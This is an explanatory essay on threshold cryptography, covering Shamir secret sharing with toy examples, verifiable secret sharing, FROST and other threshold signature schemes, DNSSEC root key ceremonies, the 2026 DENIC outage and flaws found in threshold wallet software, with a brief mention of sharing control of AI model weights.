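# Threshold cryptography, key ceremonies and key rotation as ways to share control

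## Keys, signatures and the reasons for sharing control

A cryptographic key is a number that a computer uses to keep data confidential or to prove where data came from. Most keys have one owner, but organisations divide control among several people for the few keys where a single thief or accident could do damage across a country or the whole internet. Threshold cryptography provides the mathematics for dividing control. Key ceremonies are scripted, witnessed and recorded events at which people create, use or destroy such a key. Key rotation means replacing the key with a new one from time to time.

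The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that translates names such as example.de into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010 the signatures that protect it have depended on a key of this kind. The first such key signed until October 2018 and the second until October 2026, when a third took over, according to *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, a page from the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which manages the top of the DNS. Over sixteen years, people also retire and machines wear out. How can a shared authority keep working when its people, machines and keys all change?

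Whether the answer carries over to artificial intelligence (AI) is a separate question, because people would be sharing control of model weights or compute instead of a key. Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that a computer needs to run it. They are stored as a file, which anyone with access can copy. Compute is the physical equipment, chips and data centres, that developers use to train and run models.

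### Signing and decrypting

A signing key is a secret number paired with a public key. Its holder combines it with a piece of data to produce a digital signature, which anyone with the public key can check. Nobody can use the public key to determine the secret one, as Barker and Barker (2025) state in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The rest of the scheme depends on this property. A signature that passes the check shows that someone with the signing key made it and that nobody has altered the data since. The signature does not hide the data, which travel in the open alongside it.

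Encryption keys keep files secret. In a symmetric system, one key both scrambles and restores a file, so every intended reader needs a copy of the key. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it.

Signing and decrypting leave a group of keyholders in different positions. A signature is a statement that other people choose to rely on, and they can stop relying on a key once they learn that something is wrong with it. Decryption hands over the contents, and whoever has the readable file can copy it and pass it on, so the key no longer controls who can read it. The difficulty with sharing a decryption key for AI weights is therefore that the holders may get to decide only once, whereas holders of a shared signing key decide on each signature.

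### Theft and loss

An important key can be stolen, so that someone uses it who should not, or lost, so that nobody can use it. Theft here includes misuse by an insider who is allowed in the room. Loss includes a forgotten password, a dead keyholder or a broken machine. Barker and Barker count both as compromise, listing the deletion of a key alongside its disclosure.

The harm from a stolen key depends on what the key does. A thief with an encryption key can read anything the owner encrypts with it, before or after the theft. A thief with a signing key learns no secrets but can sign false data that will pass every check. The theft also casts doubt on earlier signatures. In an example from Barker and Barker, a signed message arrives on day 1 and a thief obtains the signing key on day 15, but people discover the theft only later. The recipient may still believe the message if it has stayed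 in the recipient's possession since day 1, but that assurance now depends on the storage as well as the signature. Other people may not believe it, since the recipient could have obtained the key and altered the text.

Loss has the opposite pattern. If a decryption key is lost, everything encrypted under it becomes unreadable, permanently if the encryption is sound. If a signing key is lost, old signatures can still be checked against the public key, and the owner can create a new pair and tell people about it. Barker and Barker therefore advise against backing up most signing keys, because a second copy makes it harder to prove who signed. They allow an exception where distributing a new public key would take too long. This exception covers keys at the top of large systems, because many machines hold the old public key in their configuration. These signing keys most need a backup, but a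 stolen backup of them would also do the most harm.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which introduced one of the first methods of dividing a key, begins from the conflict between protecting a key from theft and protecting it from loss. Keeping the key in one well-guarded place is the most secure arrangement, but a single breakdown, death or act of sabotage can make it inaccessible. Copies in several places guard against that, but each gives a thief another place to try. Suppose each copy has a one per cent chance a year of being stolen and a one per cent chance of being destroyed, with all these risks independent. Keeping three copies cuts the chance of losing them all to one in a million, but raises the chance that at least one is stolen to almost three per cent. Real risks are rarely independent (one flood or one dishonest manager may reach two of the places), so the protection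 against loss would be smaller in practice.

Dividing a key so that every part is necessary makes it very hard to steal but easy to lose. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the academic society of the people who design these systems, had such a loss in its 2025 election. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that three trustees each held a portion of the key material, and counting the votes required all three, so that no two could collude to read the votes or fix the outcome. One trustee irretrievably lost his portion, so the association could not decrypt the result and had to nullify the election.

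Shamir's remedy was a threshold rule, which lets a set number of keyholders act without the rest. He had more than accidents in mind, and gave the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to take part in signing every cheque is safe but tiresome. If any three can sign together, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. Shamir thought such schemes suited groups whose members distrust each other and have conflicting interests, because a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block. Sharing a key can therefore determine who has authority as well as protect a secret.

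### The chain of trust in DNSSEC

DNSSEC is the system of signatures that lets computers check that answers from the DNS are authentic. *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements* (Arends, 2005), the standard that introduces DNSSEC, limits its purpose to showing where data came from and that they are intact. DNSSEC does not keep the data confidential. The check is done by a resolver, a computer that looks up names for users and often belongs to their internet provider. A simplified check for example.de goes as follows.

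1. The resolver fetches the address of example.de, the signature on it and the public key for example.de, which is also where York (2016), in *New RFC 7958*, starts his account of such a lookup. It checks the signature with the key.
2. A match proves little so far, since a forger could have supplied both the key and the signature. The resolver therefore turns to the level above, .de, whose signed data include a fingerprint (a hash) of the genuine key for example.de, and compares the two.
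3. The key for .de needs the same treatment. Its fingerprint is in the data of the root, the top level of the DNS, under a signature from the root's working key, the zone signing key (ZSK).
4. The root key signing key (KSK) has in turn signed the ZSK. The resolver compares the KSK with its trust anchor, a public key that it accepts because someone put it into its configuration beforehand. If they match, the check ends there and the resolver accepts the address.

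The fourth step differs in kind from the others. Wijayatunga (2026), in *Root Zone KSK Rollover*, a presentation for the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), explains that each parent authenticates its children and that the root has no parent, so confidence in its key has to come from some other trusted mechanism. In practice, software makers get the trust anchor from IANA and ship it with their products. A resolver cannot verify cryptographically that this was the right key to install. People believe it was because of what they know about how the key was created and who can use it.

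Someone who could forge root signatures could approve their own ZSK, use it to sign a false fingerprint for .de, and continue down to a false address for example.de. Every check in the list would succeed. The forger would still have to get the false answers to the victim, for instance by tampering with traffic on its way to a resolver, but DNSSEC exists to expose that tampering. Repair would be slow. Barker and Barker note that when a root key in a certificate system, which has a similar role, is compromised, every user must obtain and install a new trust anchor, and that this burden may justify elaborate precautions beforehand.

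Even without an attacker, DNS lookups would fail if the root's signatures were not renewed. DNSSEC signatures expire, and the KSK must be used to sign the root's working keys again each quarter. If those signatures lapsed, resolvers that check them would have to reject the root's data, and lookups for every name beneath the root would fail as the resolvers' cached copies expired.

Germany had a smaller version of this on 5 May 2026, when DENIC, the registry for .de, began publishing faulty signatures at about 19:30 UTC. *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026) describes the effect on Cloudflare's large public resolver. The standard required the resolver to reject the bad data, and errors rose for three hours as stored answers expired, although Cloudflare limited the errors by continuing to serve some expired answers. According to DENIC's *Final Report* (2026), only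 about a third of the signatures were valid. Resolvers that did not check signatures were unaffected. On those that did, even names whose owners had never adopted DNSSEC failed, because a resolver needs signed proof that a name has no signatures before it will accept an unsigned answer.

Cloudflare restored service for its own users at 22:17 UTC by switching off the checks for .de, which left those names open to forgery until the checks came back. Neuteboom and colleagues argue that this was justified because the failure was public and widespread and no user would have preferred an error message. That seems right for a few hours. But a lasting loss pushes operators to drop the protection that a thief would otherwise have to defeat, so loss can expose users to the same forgeries as theft.

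### Mathematics, devices and procedure

Shared control depends on limits set by mathematics, by a device, and by procedure and witnesses. People who call a system secure do not always make clear which of these they mean. The company in Shamir's example uses all three. Each executive carries a card with one share of the signing key. A machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key.

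Two executives cannot forge a cheque by combining their shares. Shamir proved that when one share is missing, every possible value of the key is still equally likely, so no amount of computing helps. Whether the rebuilt key is destroyed depends on how the machine works. Someone who altered the machine could keep the key and would then need no executives at all. Neither the cards nor the machine can establish that the cheque should go out. Three honest executives may sign a false invoice if nobody has told them what to check before they insert their cards, and the company can rely only on its rules, its records and whoever is watching to prevent this.

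Mathematical limits vary in strength. Shamir's limit holds against unlimited computing power, but the one that stops people from working out a signing key from its public key does not. *Rolling the root key* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes breaking a key as infeasible, which does not mean impossible, and notes that the longer a key is in use, the longer attackers have to work on it. Barker and Barker expect future quantum computers to defeat several signature methods now in wide use. A signing key would therefore need replacing at some point even if people and machines were faultless.

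Keys are usually stored in a hardware security module (HSM), which resists tampering and uses them only when people meet its access rules. Those rules hold only as long as the hardware and software behave as their makers intended. Procedures seldom make an act impossible, but they make it hard to carry out unnoticed, which is why ICANN holds the signing ceremonies for the root key-signing key (KSK) in public view and pays for outside audits. IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive KSK audit without exceptions, for the period ending 30 November 2025. This record is good evidence that staff followed the controls the auditors examined, but weaker evidence about situations that no control covers.

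DENIC had also tested its signing system, and outside auditors had examined it, before it went into service in April 2026. The outage came the following month, while DENIC was routinely replacing a signing key. Its software was supposed to create one key pair and load it into all three HSMs. Instead, it created three different pairs under the same identifier and loaded one into each HSM, so two of them signed with keys that did not match the published public key. DENIC found no attack and no malfunction in the HSMs themselves. The fault could not appear in testing because the test environment had only one HSM. DENIC's monitoring tools detected the bad signatures as intended after they were published, but DENIC mishandled the alerts and nobody intervened in time.

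## Splitting a secret among several people

Physical locks are a cumbersome way to enforce a threshold rule. Shamir begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. They need 462 locks, one to keep out each possible group of five, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead gives each person a single number.

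If every keyholder has to take part, addition is enough to split the secret. The dealer, who splits the secret, gives every keyholder but one a random number, and gives the last keyholder the secret plus the sum of those numbers. A group missing even one of these shares learns nothing about the secret. Karnin, Greene and Hellman (1983) describe this method in *On Secret Sharing Systems*, along with its drawback that losing a single share destroys the secret. The cryptologists lost their 2025 election result for the same reason.

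### Shamir's scheme

Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1, a formula whose highest power of x is t − 1. With only t − 1 points, many such polynomials still fit. Shamir's scheme relies on both facts.

1. The dealer picks a prime number p that is larger than the secret s and larger than the number of keyholders. All arithmetic is then modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p.
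2. The dealer draws t − 1 random numbers from 0 to p − 1 and uses them as coefficients of a polynomial whose constant term is the secret: f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + …, up to the power t − 1. At x = 0 every other term vanishes, so f(0) = s.
3. The dealer privately gives f(1) to keyholder 1, f(2) to keyholder 2 and so on, then destroys the polynomial.
4. Any t keyholders can pool their shares and calculate f(0) by Lagrange interpolation, which amounts to a weighted sum of the shares. To find the weight for keyholder i, they take j / (j − i) for every other keyholder j in the quorum and multiply the results together.

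Suppose the secret is 7, p is 17, and any three of five keyholders should be able to recover the secret. The dealer draws 3 and 5, so f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x².

| Keyholder | Value of f | Share (remainder modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 33 | 16 |
| 3 | 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 99 | 14 |
| 5 | 147 | 11 |

When keyholders 1, 3 and 5 meet, their weights are 15/8, −10/8 and 3/8. Dividing by 8 modulo 17 means multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. The weights therefore become 4, 3 and 11. The weighted sum is 4 × 15 + 3 × 10 + 11 × 11 = 211, which leaves a remainder of 7. Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 would use the weights 3, −3 and 1 and also get 7.

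Three shares determine the whole polynomial, so the three people who combine theirs can work out the other two people's shares as well as the secret. This makes it harder to trace a leaked share to its owner.

### Why two shares reveal nothing

If only keyholders 1 and 3 conspire, they know the shares 15 and 10 but not keyholder 5's share, y. The secret is 4 × 15 + 3 × 10 + 11y, which equals 5 + 11y modulo 17. If y is 0, the secret is 5; if y is 1, it is 16; if y is 2, it is 10. As y runs from 0 to 16, every possible secret appears exactly once, so guessing the missing share is exactly as hard as guessing the secret.

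The polynomials x + 14x² and 1 + 11x + 3x² both fit the two known shares, but the first has the secret 0 and the second has the secret 1. Exactly one polynomial fits the shares for each of the 17 candidate secrets, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any of these 17 polynomials.

More computing power therefore does not help the two conspirators find the secret. An attacker who tries every key on an encrypted file can recognise the right one because the file becomes readable, but all 17 possible secrets fit the conspirators' shares equally well. If they already had reason to think the secret was 7, the shares neither strengthen nor weaken that reason.

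The proof depends on two details. First, the arithmetic must be modular. With ordinary whole numbers and no negative coefficients, keyholders 1 and 3 would hold 15 and 61, and could narrow the secret to 1, 4 or 7. Second, the coefficients must be truly random, with zero allowed. If a programmer excluded zero as the x² coefficient because it looked unsafe, keyholders 1 and 3 could rule out the secret 9, the only candidate that requires a zero there. The guarantee depends on how many shares a thief collects, however long that takes, so someone who steals one share a year has enough after three years unless the keyholders have refreshed their shares in the meantime.

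George Blakley published a geometric scheme in the same year. In the version for three keyholders, the dealer picks a point in space and gives each person a plane through it. Block (2026) explains in *CS 594*, a set of lecture slides, that three suitably chosen planes meet only at that point. Two planes meet in a line, so two keyholders together can narrow down the point. The dealer should therefore use only one coordinate of the point as the secret, and choose planes so that the line contains a point for every possible value of that coordinate. Karnin and colleagues found a general method that includes Shamir's scheme as a special case and works as a more predictable version of Blakley's.

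### Splitting a file or splitting its key

Each share in Shamir's scheme is as large as the secret. Karnin and colleagues proved that no threshold scheme with the same secrecy can have smaller shares. The example shows why, since the last share to arrive must determine which of 17 secrets is the true one and therefore needs at least 17 possible values.

In Shamir's scheme, each share is about as large as the secret. This hardly matters for a key, but a one-terabyte file split among five people becomes five terabytes of shares, and a quorum of three has to bring three terabytes together. The usual alternative is to encrypt the file and split only the encryption key, which is typically 256 bits, so each share takes about 32 bytes. Shamir intended encryption to protect the data and the threshold scheme to protect the key, because encrypting the key would only create another key to protect.

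Encrypting a large file and splitting only the key saves space, but secrecy then depends on the cipher, which a future attacker might break, as well as on the proof about polynomials. Someone also has to keep the encrypted file available, although copies can be stored almost anywhere. A 32-byte key is also easier to steal unnoticed than three terabytes of shares. Anyone who sees the key once can write it on a slip of paper and open any copy of that encrypted file from then on, whatever the keyholders later do with their shares. Encryption is still the sensible choice for most large files, but the key needs careful protection.

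Shares can be smaller than the secret if the designers accept weaker secrecy. Karnin and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-bit secret cut into ten segments. Each keyholder receives 100 bits, and ten keyholders are needed to recover the secret. Nine keyholders who pool their shares still know nothing about any single segment, but they lack only 100 bits of information about the whole secret.

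### False shares

Suppose keyholder 5 dishonestly submits 12 instead of 11. The weighted sum becomes 222, the remainder modulo 17 is 1, and the other two keyholders compute the wrong secret. Keyholder 5 can still recover the real one. Knowing that the false share was one too high and that its weight is 11, keyholder 5 subtracts 11 from 1 and gets −10, which is 7 modulo 17.

With exactly three shares, nobody can detect a false one, because any three values fit some polynomial. A fourth share would expose a mismatch, and a fifth would identify the false share if there is only one, but recovery would then need more people than the threshold. Karnin and colleagues suggest that the dealer also publish the output of a one-way function applied to the secret. Such a function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The group can apply it to whatever they recover and compare the result with the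 published value. For a signing key, the public key already serves this purpose. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not whose share was false.

A bad dealer can do more damage by handing out shares that do not all lie on one polynomial, a problem Feldman (1987) considers in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*. Different quorums then recover different secrets, and the keyholders may not notice. An honest dealer with faulty software could cause the same problem, much as DENIC's software loaded three different keys into devices that should all have held the same key. The keyholders might discover the error only in an emergency years later, when the original secret is gone.

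Feldman's remedy lets each keyholder check a share on arrival. It uses a number g and a large prime modulus for which raising g to a power is easy but finding the power from the result, the discrete logarithm problem, is infeasible as far as anyone knows. For a threshold of three, the dealer publishes A₀ = g^s, A₁ = g^a₁ and A₂ = g^a₂. Keyholder i then checks that

g^f(i) = A₀ · A₁^i · A₂^(i²)

The equation works because multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the right-hand side is g raised to f(i) = s + a₁i + a₂i². The keyholder confirms that the share lies on the dealer's polynomial without seeing the polynomial.

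In the example, g can be 8 with remainders taken modulo 103, because the powers of 8 then repeat after exactly 17 steps. The dealer publishes 72, 100 and 14. Keyholder 2, whose share is 16, calculates 8¹⁶ and 72 × 100² × 14⁴ and gets 13 for both. With a false share of 15, the first calculation would have given 66 instead of 13. The same check at recovery identifies anyone who hands in a false share.

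Publishing g^s weakens the secrecy. In this example, anyone can find the secret by listing the powers of 8 until 72 appears, at the seventh. In real systems the list is far too long to search, but the secret is no longer safe from someone with unlimited computing power. Anyone can also check a guess against g^s. This is harmless if the secret is a long random key, but someone could find a four-digit PIN by trying every possibility. Feldman's full protocol includes extra steps to hide secrets that are easy to guess.

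Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, reverses the trade. His dealer draws a second random polynomial and gives each keyholder a value from both, sᵢ and tᵢ. The dealer then publishes E₀, E₁ and E₂, each of which combines a coefficient from the first polynomial, as a power of g, with one from the second, as a power of another number h. The check becomes

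g^sᵢ · h^tᵢ = E₀ · E₁^i · E₂^(i²)

The second polynomial masks the first, so the published values reveal nothing about the secret, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. However, each keyholder has to store twice as much, and a dealer who could work out which power of g equals h could hand out inconsistent shares that pass the check.

Pedersen also proved that no scheme of this type can provide both guarantees in full. If even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not produce inconsistent shares, then two keyholders with the same power could search for any third share that passes the check and combine it with their own to recover the true secret.

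The better choice depends on how long the secret must be protected. To cheat under Pedersen's scheme, a dealer must solve the discrete logarithm problem before handing out the last share. An attacker on Feldman's scheme can save the published values and wait decades for a computer that can recover the secret from them. Pedersen's scheme is therefore safer for a key that protects long-lived files. For a signing key based on discrete logarithms, Feldman's scheme reveals little, because g^s is already the public key. Quantum computers threaten such signing keys under either scheme. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) notes that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature and public-key encryption standards by 2035.

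A 2024 specification for threshold signatures, the RFC Editor's *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, uses Feldman's check and requires keyholders to stop if a share fails it. They must also stop if they have not all received the same published values, since a dealer could otherwise send each keyholder different values that make a false share pass. People must then decide what to do, because the check alone does not show the others whether a keyholder who complains received a bad share or is lying. According to *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, most research assumes an honest majority, mainly because a corrupt recipient then cannot stop an honest dealer from completing the split.

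Shares may be consistent with each other even if the dealer has split the wrong secret. As Pedersen observes, the keyholders know nothing about the secret when they verify their shares, so they can't tell whether it is what the dealer claims. A dealer could split a random number, say that it opens the backup and pass every check. The keyholders can rule this out only by checking the secret against something known independently, such as a public key or a test decryption.

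### Creating a key without a dealer

Even an honest dealer has seen the whole secret. According to the RFC Editor's specification, the keyholders have to trust the dealer to generate good random numbers, keep the secret values confidential and delete them after handing out the shares. Nobody can prove mathematically that the dealer has deleted them. *The Key to FROST*, a post by the Bitcoin technology company Blockstream, calls the dealer a single point of failure because a malicious or hacked dealer could lead to the theft of everything in a jointly held wallet.

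Distributed key generation removes the dealer by making every keyholder a dealer for part of the key. In Pedersen's version, each keyholder picks a random number and splits it among the whole group with verifiable shares. Each then adds up the shares received from everyone. Because the sum of several polynomials is another polynomial, these totals are valid shares of the sum of the random numbers, which is the secret. If the five numbers were 2, 11, 6, 15 and 7, the secret would be 41 modulo 17, or 7, but no one would ever do this addition. Keyholders sign the shares they send, so anyone who receives a bad one can publish it as evidence.

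One honest participant is enough to make the result random, provided that fewer than t of the others conspire, because adding a truly random number to anything gives a random total. But a dishonest participant who sees the others' public values first can decide whether to stay in or get disqualified, and so choose between two possible keys. Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, showed that an attacker who controls a few participants can bias the keys generated by a widely used protocol of Pedersen's. They designed a replacement that guarantees uniformly random keys but requires more communication. They also proved that the older protocol is still good enough for some purposes, including threshold versions of Schnorr signatures, which FROST produces.

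Complexity may be the larger obstacle. Blockstream suggests that difficult key generation is one of the most likely reasons few production systems use FROST. In its call, NIST asks for distributed methods whose keys can replace ordinarily generated ones. NIST is still gathering and comparing designs, and it scheduled 24 preview talks on proposed schemes for September and October 2026.

### Recovery puts the secret in one place

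Verifiable shares and distributed generation protect a secret until someone uses it. At recovery the shares come together on one machine, and whoever controls that machine then holds the whole secret alone. Shamir's cheque-signing device contains no secret information between signings, so his argument that it needs no protection against inspection applies only then.

A keyholder can gain the same advantage without touching the machine. If three keyholders read their shares aloud in turn, the last has already heard the other two and can calculate the secret, then refuse to contribute. Issuing new shares does not fix such a leak, because the thief has the key itself, so the owners have to replace the key. Threshold signatures avoid this danger for signing keys by letting keyholders sign with their shares, so the key never exists in one place.

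## Signing together without assembling the key

Calculating a Schnorr signature, the kind FROST produces, takes one multiplication and one addition. Each keyholder can therefore do the arithmetic on their own share of the key, and the results add up to a signature without anyone combining the shares.

### A joint Schnorr signature

Someone who holds the whole key s starts by drawing a fresh random number k, called a nonce, and calculating R = g^k. Hashing R, the public key and the message together gives a number c, the challenge. The signer's answer is z = k + c·s, and the signature consists of R and z. Anyone can recompute c and check that

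g^z = R · P^c

where P is the public key, g^s. The nonce hides s in the answer. A forger has to fix R before learning c, and without s cannot then find a z that fits.

Keyholders 1, 3 and 5 from the earlier example can sign with the key 7 as follows, again using powers of 8 modulo 103.

1. They draw the nonces 2, 5 and 6, keep them secret, and announce 8², 8⁵ and 8⁶, which are 64, 14 and 9.
2. A coordinator multiplies the announcements and gets R = 30. This is 8¹³, because 2 + 5 + 6 = 13, but nobody has seen all three nonces.
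3. Everyone hashes R, the public key 72 and the message. Suppose the result is c = 9.
4. Keyholder i returns a partial answer zᵢ = kᵢ + c·λᵢ·sᵢ, where kᵢ is the nonce, sᵢ the share and λᵢ the weight from Shamir's scheme.

| Keyholder | Nonce | Weight | Share | Calculation | Partial answer (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 2 + 9 × 4 × 15 = 542 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 + 9 × 3 × 10 = 275 | 3 |
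| 5 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 6 + 9 × 11 × 11 = 1,095 | 7 |

The partial answers add up to 25, which is 8 modulo 17. One person holding the whole key, 7, and the whole nonce, 13, would calculate 13 + 9 × 7 = 76, which is also 8 modulo 17. The signature passes the check because 8⁸ and 30 × 72⁹ are both 61 modulo 103.

The coordinator handles no secrets. Under the RFC Editor's specification of FROST, a corrupt coordinator can prevent a signature but cannot forge one, even with the help of t − 1 keyholders. FROST produces an ordinary signature, and two of the specified variants work with existing software for checking Ed25519 and Ed448 signatures. This makes adoption easy, because the people who rely on the key need not change anything. However, the signature alone is no evidence that anyone ever divided the key, since one person with the whole key could have produced it.

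### Why signing sessions must not mix

The simple protocol above is insecure if keyholders take part in several signing sessions at once. Suppose keyholders 1 and 3 conspire, while keyholder 5 is honest and willing to sign harmless messages. The conspirators open two sessions, and keyholder 5 announces 9 and 79, which hide the nonces 6 and 4. Multiplying the two announced values gives 8¹⁰, so the conspirators can already work out the challenge that a message of their own would have if keyholder 5 had used the nonce 10. Suppose that challenge is 9.

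The conspirators then vary their own nonces in the two open sessions until the challenges are 3 and 6, which add up to 9. Keyholder 5 answers 12 in one session and 16 in the other. The sum is 28, or 11 modulo 17, which is what keyholder 5 would have answered to the challenge 9 with the nonce 10. The conspirators add their own partial answers to get a valid signature on a message that keyholder 5 has never seen.

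Finding challenges of realistic size that add up correctly would take far too much searching with two sessions, but there is a fast method when a few hundred sessions are open at once. Keyholders could refuse to run sessions in parallel, but a busy service needs parallel sessions.

FROST prevents this attack by having each keyholder use two nonces, d and e, per signature. The keyholder signs with the combined nonce d + ρ·e. The binding factor ρ is a hash of the public key, the message, everyone's announcements and the keyholder's own number. If keyholder 5 draws d = 1 and e = 8, and ρ is 7, the combined nonce is 1 + 7 × 8 = 57, or 6 modulo 17. With a different message, ρ might be 3 and the combined nonce 8. If conspirators change their own nonces or the message in a session, they also change keyholder 5's combined nonce, so they cannot calculate a target first and then steer the challenges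 towards it.

The specification requires keyholders to delete a nonce after one use, because using it twice can reveal the keyholder's share. If keyholder 5 used the nonce 6 for the challenge 9 and again for the challenge 4, the answers would be 7 and 14. Subtracting one from the other cancels the nonce, and anyone who saw both could calculate that the share is 11. The specification also forbids deriving the nonce from the key and the message instead of drawing it at random, though this is a common safeguard when one person signs alone. In a group, a dishonest keyholder could ask the group to sign the same message twice but change their announcement the second time, and an honest keyholder would answer two challenges with the same nonce.

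FROST takes two rounds of messages, though keyholders can complete the first before they know what they will sign. If anyone chosen for a session sends a malformed answer or no answer, signing fails and the group must start again, normally without that person.

### BLS, RSA and ECDSA

BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, need only one round because they use no nonce. The signer turns the message into a group element H and raises H to the power of the key. If H is 14 in the example, keyholders 1, 3 and 5 return 14¹⁵, 14¹⁰ and 14¹¹, or 72, 13 and 79. The coordinator raises these to the weights 4, 3 and 11 and multiplies the results to get 8, which equals 14⁷. Keyholders don't have to be online at the same time, and every quorum produces the same signature. The drawback is that checking a signature requires a pairing, an operation that the toy group lacks and much existing software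 doesn't support. NIST has not standardised BLS and lists the threshold version among its "special" schemes.

RSA, which the DNS root uses, also needs no nonce. A signature is the message raised to a secret power d modulo a large number N. If three people hold numbers that add up to d, each can raise the message to their own number, and multiplying the results gives the signature. A threshold version is harder because the weights contain fractions, and dividing requires a number that must stay secret, since anyone who knows it can calculate d. Designers avoid the division by scaling the weights up to whole numbers. Creating the key without a dealer still takes a lot of computation, because N has to be the product of two primes that nobody knows.

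ECDSA, the method behind most Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets, is the hardest of these to share. Its answer is (h + r·s)/k, where h is a hash of the message and r comes from the public half of the nonce. The keyholders must therefore multiply two secrets that they hold only in parts, the key and the inverse of the nonce. If two people hold u₁ and u₂, which add up to that inverse, and s₁ and s₂, which add up to the key, the product is

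u₁s₁ + u₁s₂ + u₂s₁ + u₂s₂

Each keyholder can calculate one of the outer terms alone, but the middle terms combine one keyholder's secret with the other's. Many protocols use Paillier encryption for the middle terms because it lets one keyholder do arithmetic on the other's encrypted number without decrypting it. The keyholders then have to prove to each other, without revealing their secrets, that the encrypted numbers are properly formed. Programmers can make mistakes in implementing each of these proofs.

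### Flaws in wallet software

In August 2023, two companies published attacks that extracted whole keys from threshold ECDSA software. Fireblocks, a digital asset custody company, reported vulnerabilities in more than 15 wallet providers. Verichains, a blockchain security firm, showed that a single malicious keyholder could recover the key after one or two signatures without disrupting the protocol or alerting the other keyholders. Both companies had a commercial interest in the findings, and Fireblocks pointed out that its own protocols were unaffected, but the flaws are not in doubt because both companies built working exploits.

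GG18 and GG20, two widely used protocols, did not require keyholders to check each other's Paillier modulus, the public number the encryption depends on. According to Fireblocks' *GG18 and GG20 Paillier Key Vulnerability Technical Report*, the flaw was in the pseudocode, so a programmer who followed the specification perfectly would have reproduced it. For another protocol, Lindell17, the providers handled failed signatures differently from the academic paper, and each failure could expose part of the key.

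The attacks that Verichains found exploited smaller decisions. One proof protects against cheating by posing 128 yes-or-no challenges, and a cheater has an even chance of passing each one. Programmers at Multichain, a service for moving assets between blockchains, cut the number to one to save time, which left a cheater with a 50 per cent chance of passing and unlimited private attempts. A popular library from the exchange Binance joined values with a dollar sign before hashing them, although the values could contain dollar signs too. Two different lists could therefore produce the same hash, and an attacker could rearrange a false proof after seeing the challenges.

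Auditors from Kudelski Security had reported the dollar-sign problem in 2019, but they underestimated what an attacker could do with it and rated it low in severity. Binance's fix that year did not remove the cause, and other projects copied the code. One of them, THORChain, halted its network in March 2023 after Verichains sent it a working exploit. Its vaults held about 180 million dollars at the time.

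A security proof assumes that everyone performs every required check and that each message can be read in only one way. This software met neither condition, so the proofs offered its users little protection. Repairing the code was not enough, because an attacker might already hold the old key, so Verichains advised owners to create new keys and move their assets. FROST avoids Paillier encryption and most of the zero-knowledge proofs, which leaves fewer places for such mistakes, but a programming error that reuses a nonce can still reveal a key share.

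### Towards a standard

This work has not yet produced a formal standard for threshold signatures. The FROST specification represents the consensus of a research group and carries a notice that it is not a standard. NIST's call for submissions, set out by Brandão and Peralta, may lead to recommendations. A threshold scheme for a signature method that NIST already specifies must produce signatures that ordinary software accepts. Each submission must include open-source code, measurements and a proof of security against keyholders who actively break the rules.

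Teams had submitted 60 preliminary proposals by the end of the third round of talks on 13 October 2026. They include FROST and several rivals for Schnorr signatures, at least half a dozen schemes for ECDSA, and three for ML-DSA, NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard. NIST had planned to receive complete packages by 19 October, but then put off confirming a deadline until after the talks. Its first report on the submissions was due in about 2027 under the original timetable. An organisation that wants a government-approved threshold scheme will therefore have to wait. The planned 2035 cut-off for quantum-vulnerable methods also covers their threshold versions, although NIST may still allow them combined with a quantum-resistant method.

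### Threshold signatures against quantum computers

An ML-DSA signature takes 2,420, 3,309 or 4,627 bytes depending on the security level, according to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026), while an Ed25519 signature takes 64. The answer in ML-DSA has the same form as Schnorr's, z = y + c·s, but y, c and s consist of many small numbers, and z must be small too. If z is too close to the permitted limit, it would reveal something about s, so the signer discards it and tries again. A single signer can do this privately. Celi, del Pino and colleagues explain in *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* that in a group, the decision to discard depends on the final sum, which nobody may see until the group knows it is safe.

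Shamir's weights cause a further problem because multiplying by a large weight makes a small partial answer large. In the toy example, 3/8 turned into 11, which is large for a number below 17. Celi and colleagues instead give each keyholder many small pieces of the key, arranged like the locks on the scientists' cabinet, so that each possible group of t − 1 people lacks one piece. Every keyholder checks their own partial answer and discards it if it would leak information. The final check on the sum only ensures that it fits the standard format.

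The number of pieces grows as fast as the number of locks did. With 60 keyholders and a threshold of seven, each keyholder would hold about 45 million pieces. Celi and colleagues give settings for up to six keyholders, who each exchange between 21 and 1,050 kB on average per signature. Celi, Delerue and colleagues (2026) presented a version called Mithril to NIST and reported that signing between continents takes less than a second. Six keyholders are enough for many companies, which often require two of three to sign, but too few for a body that wants keyholders from every region of the world.

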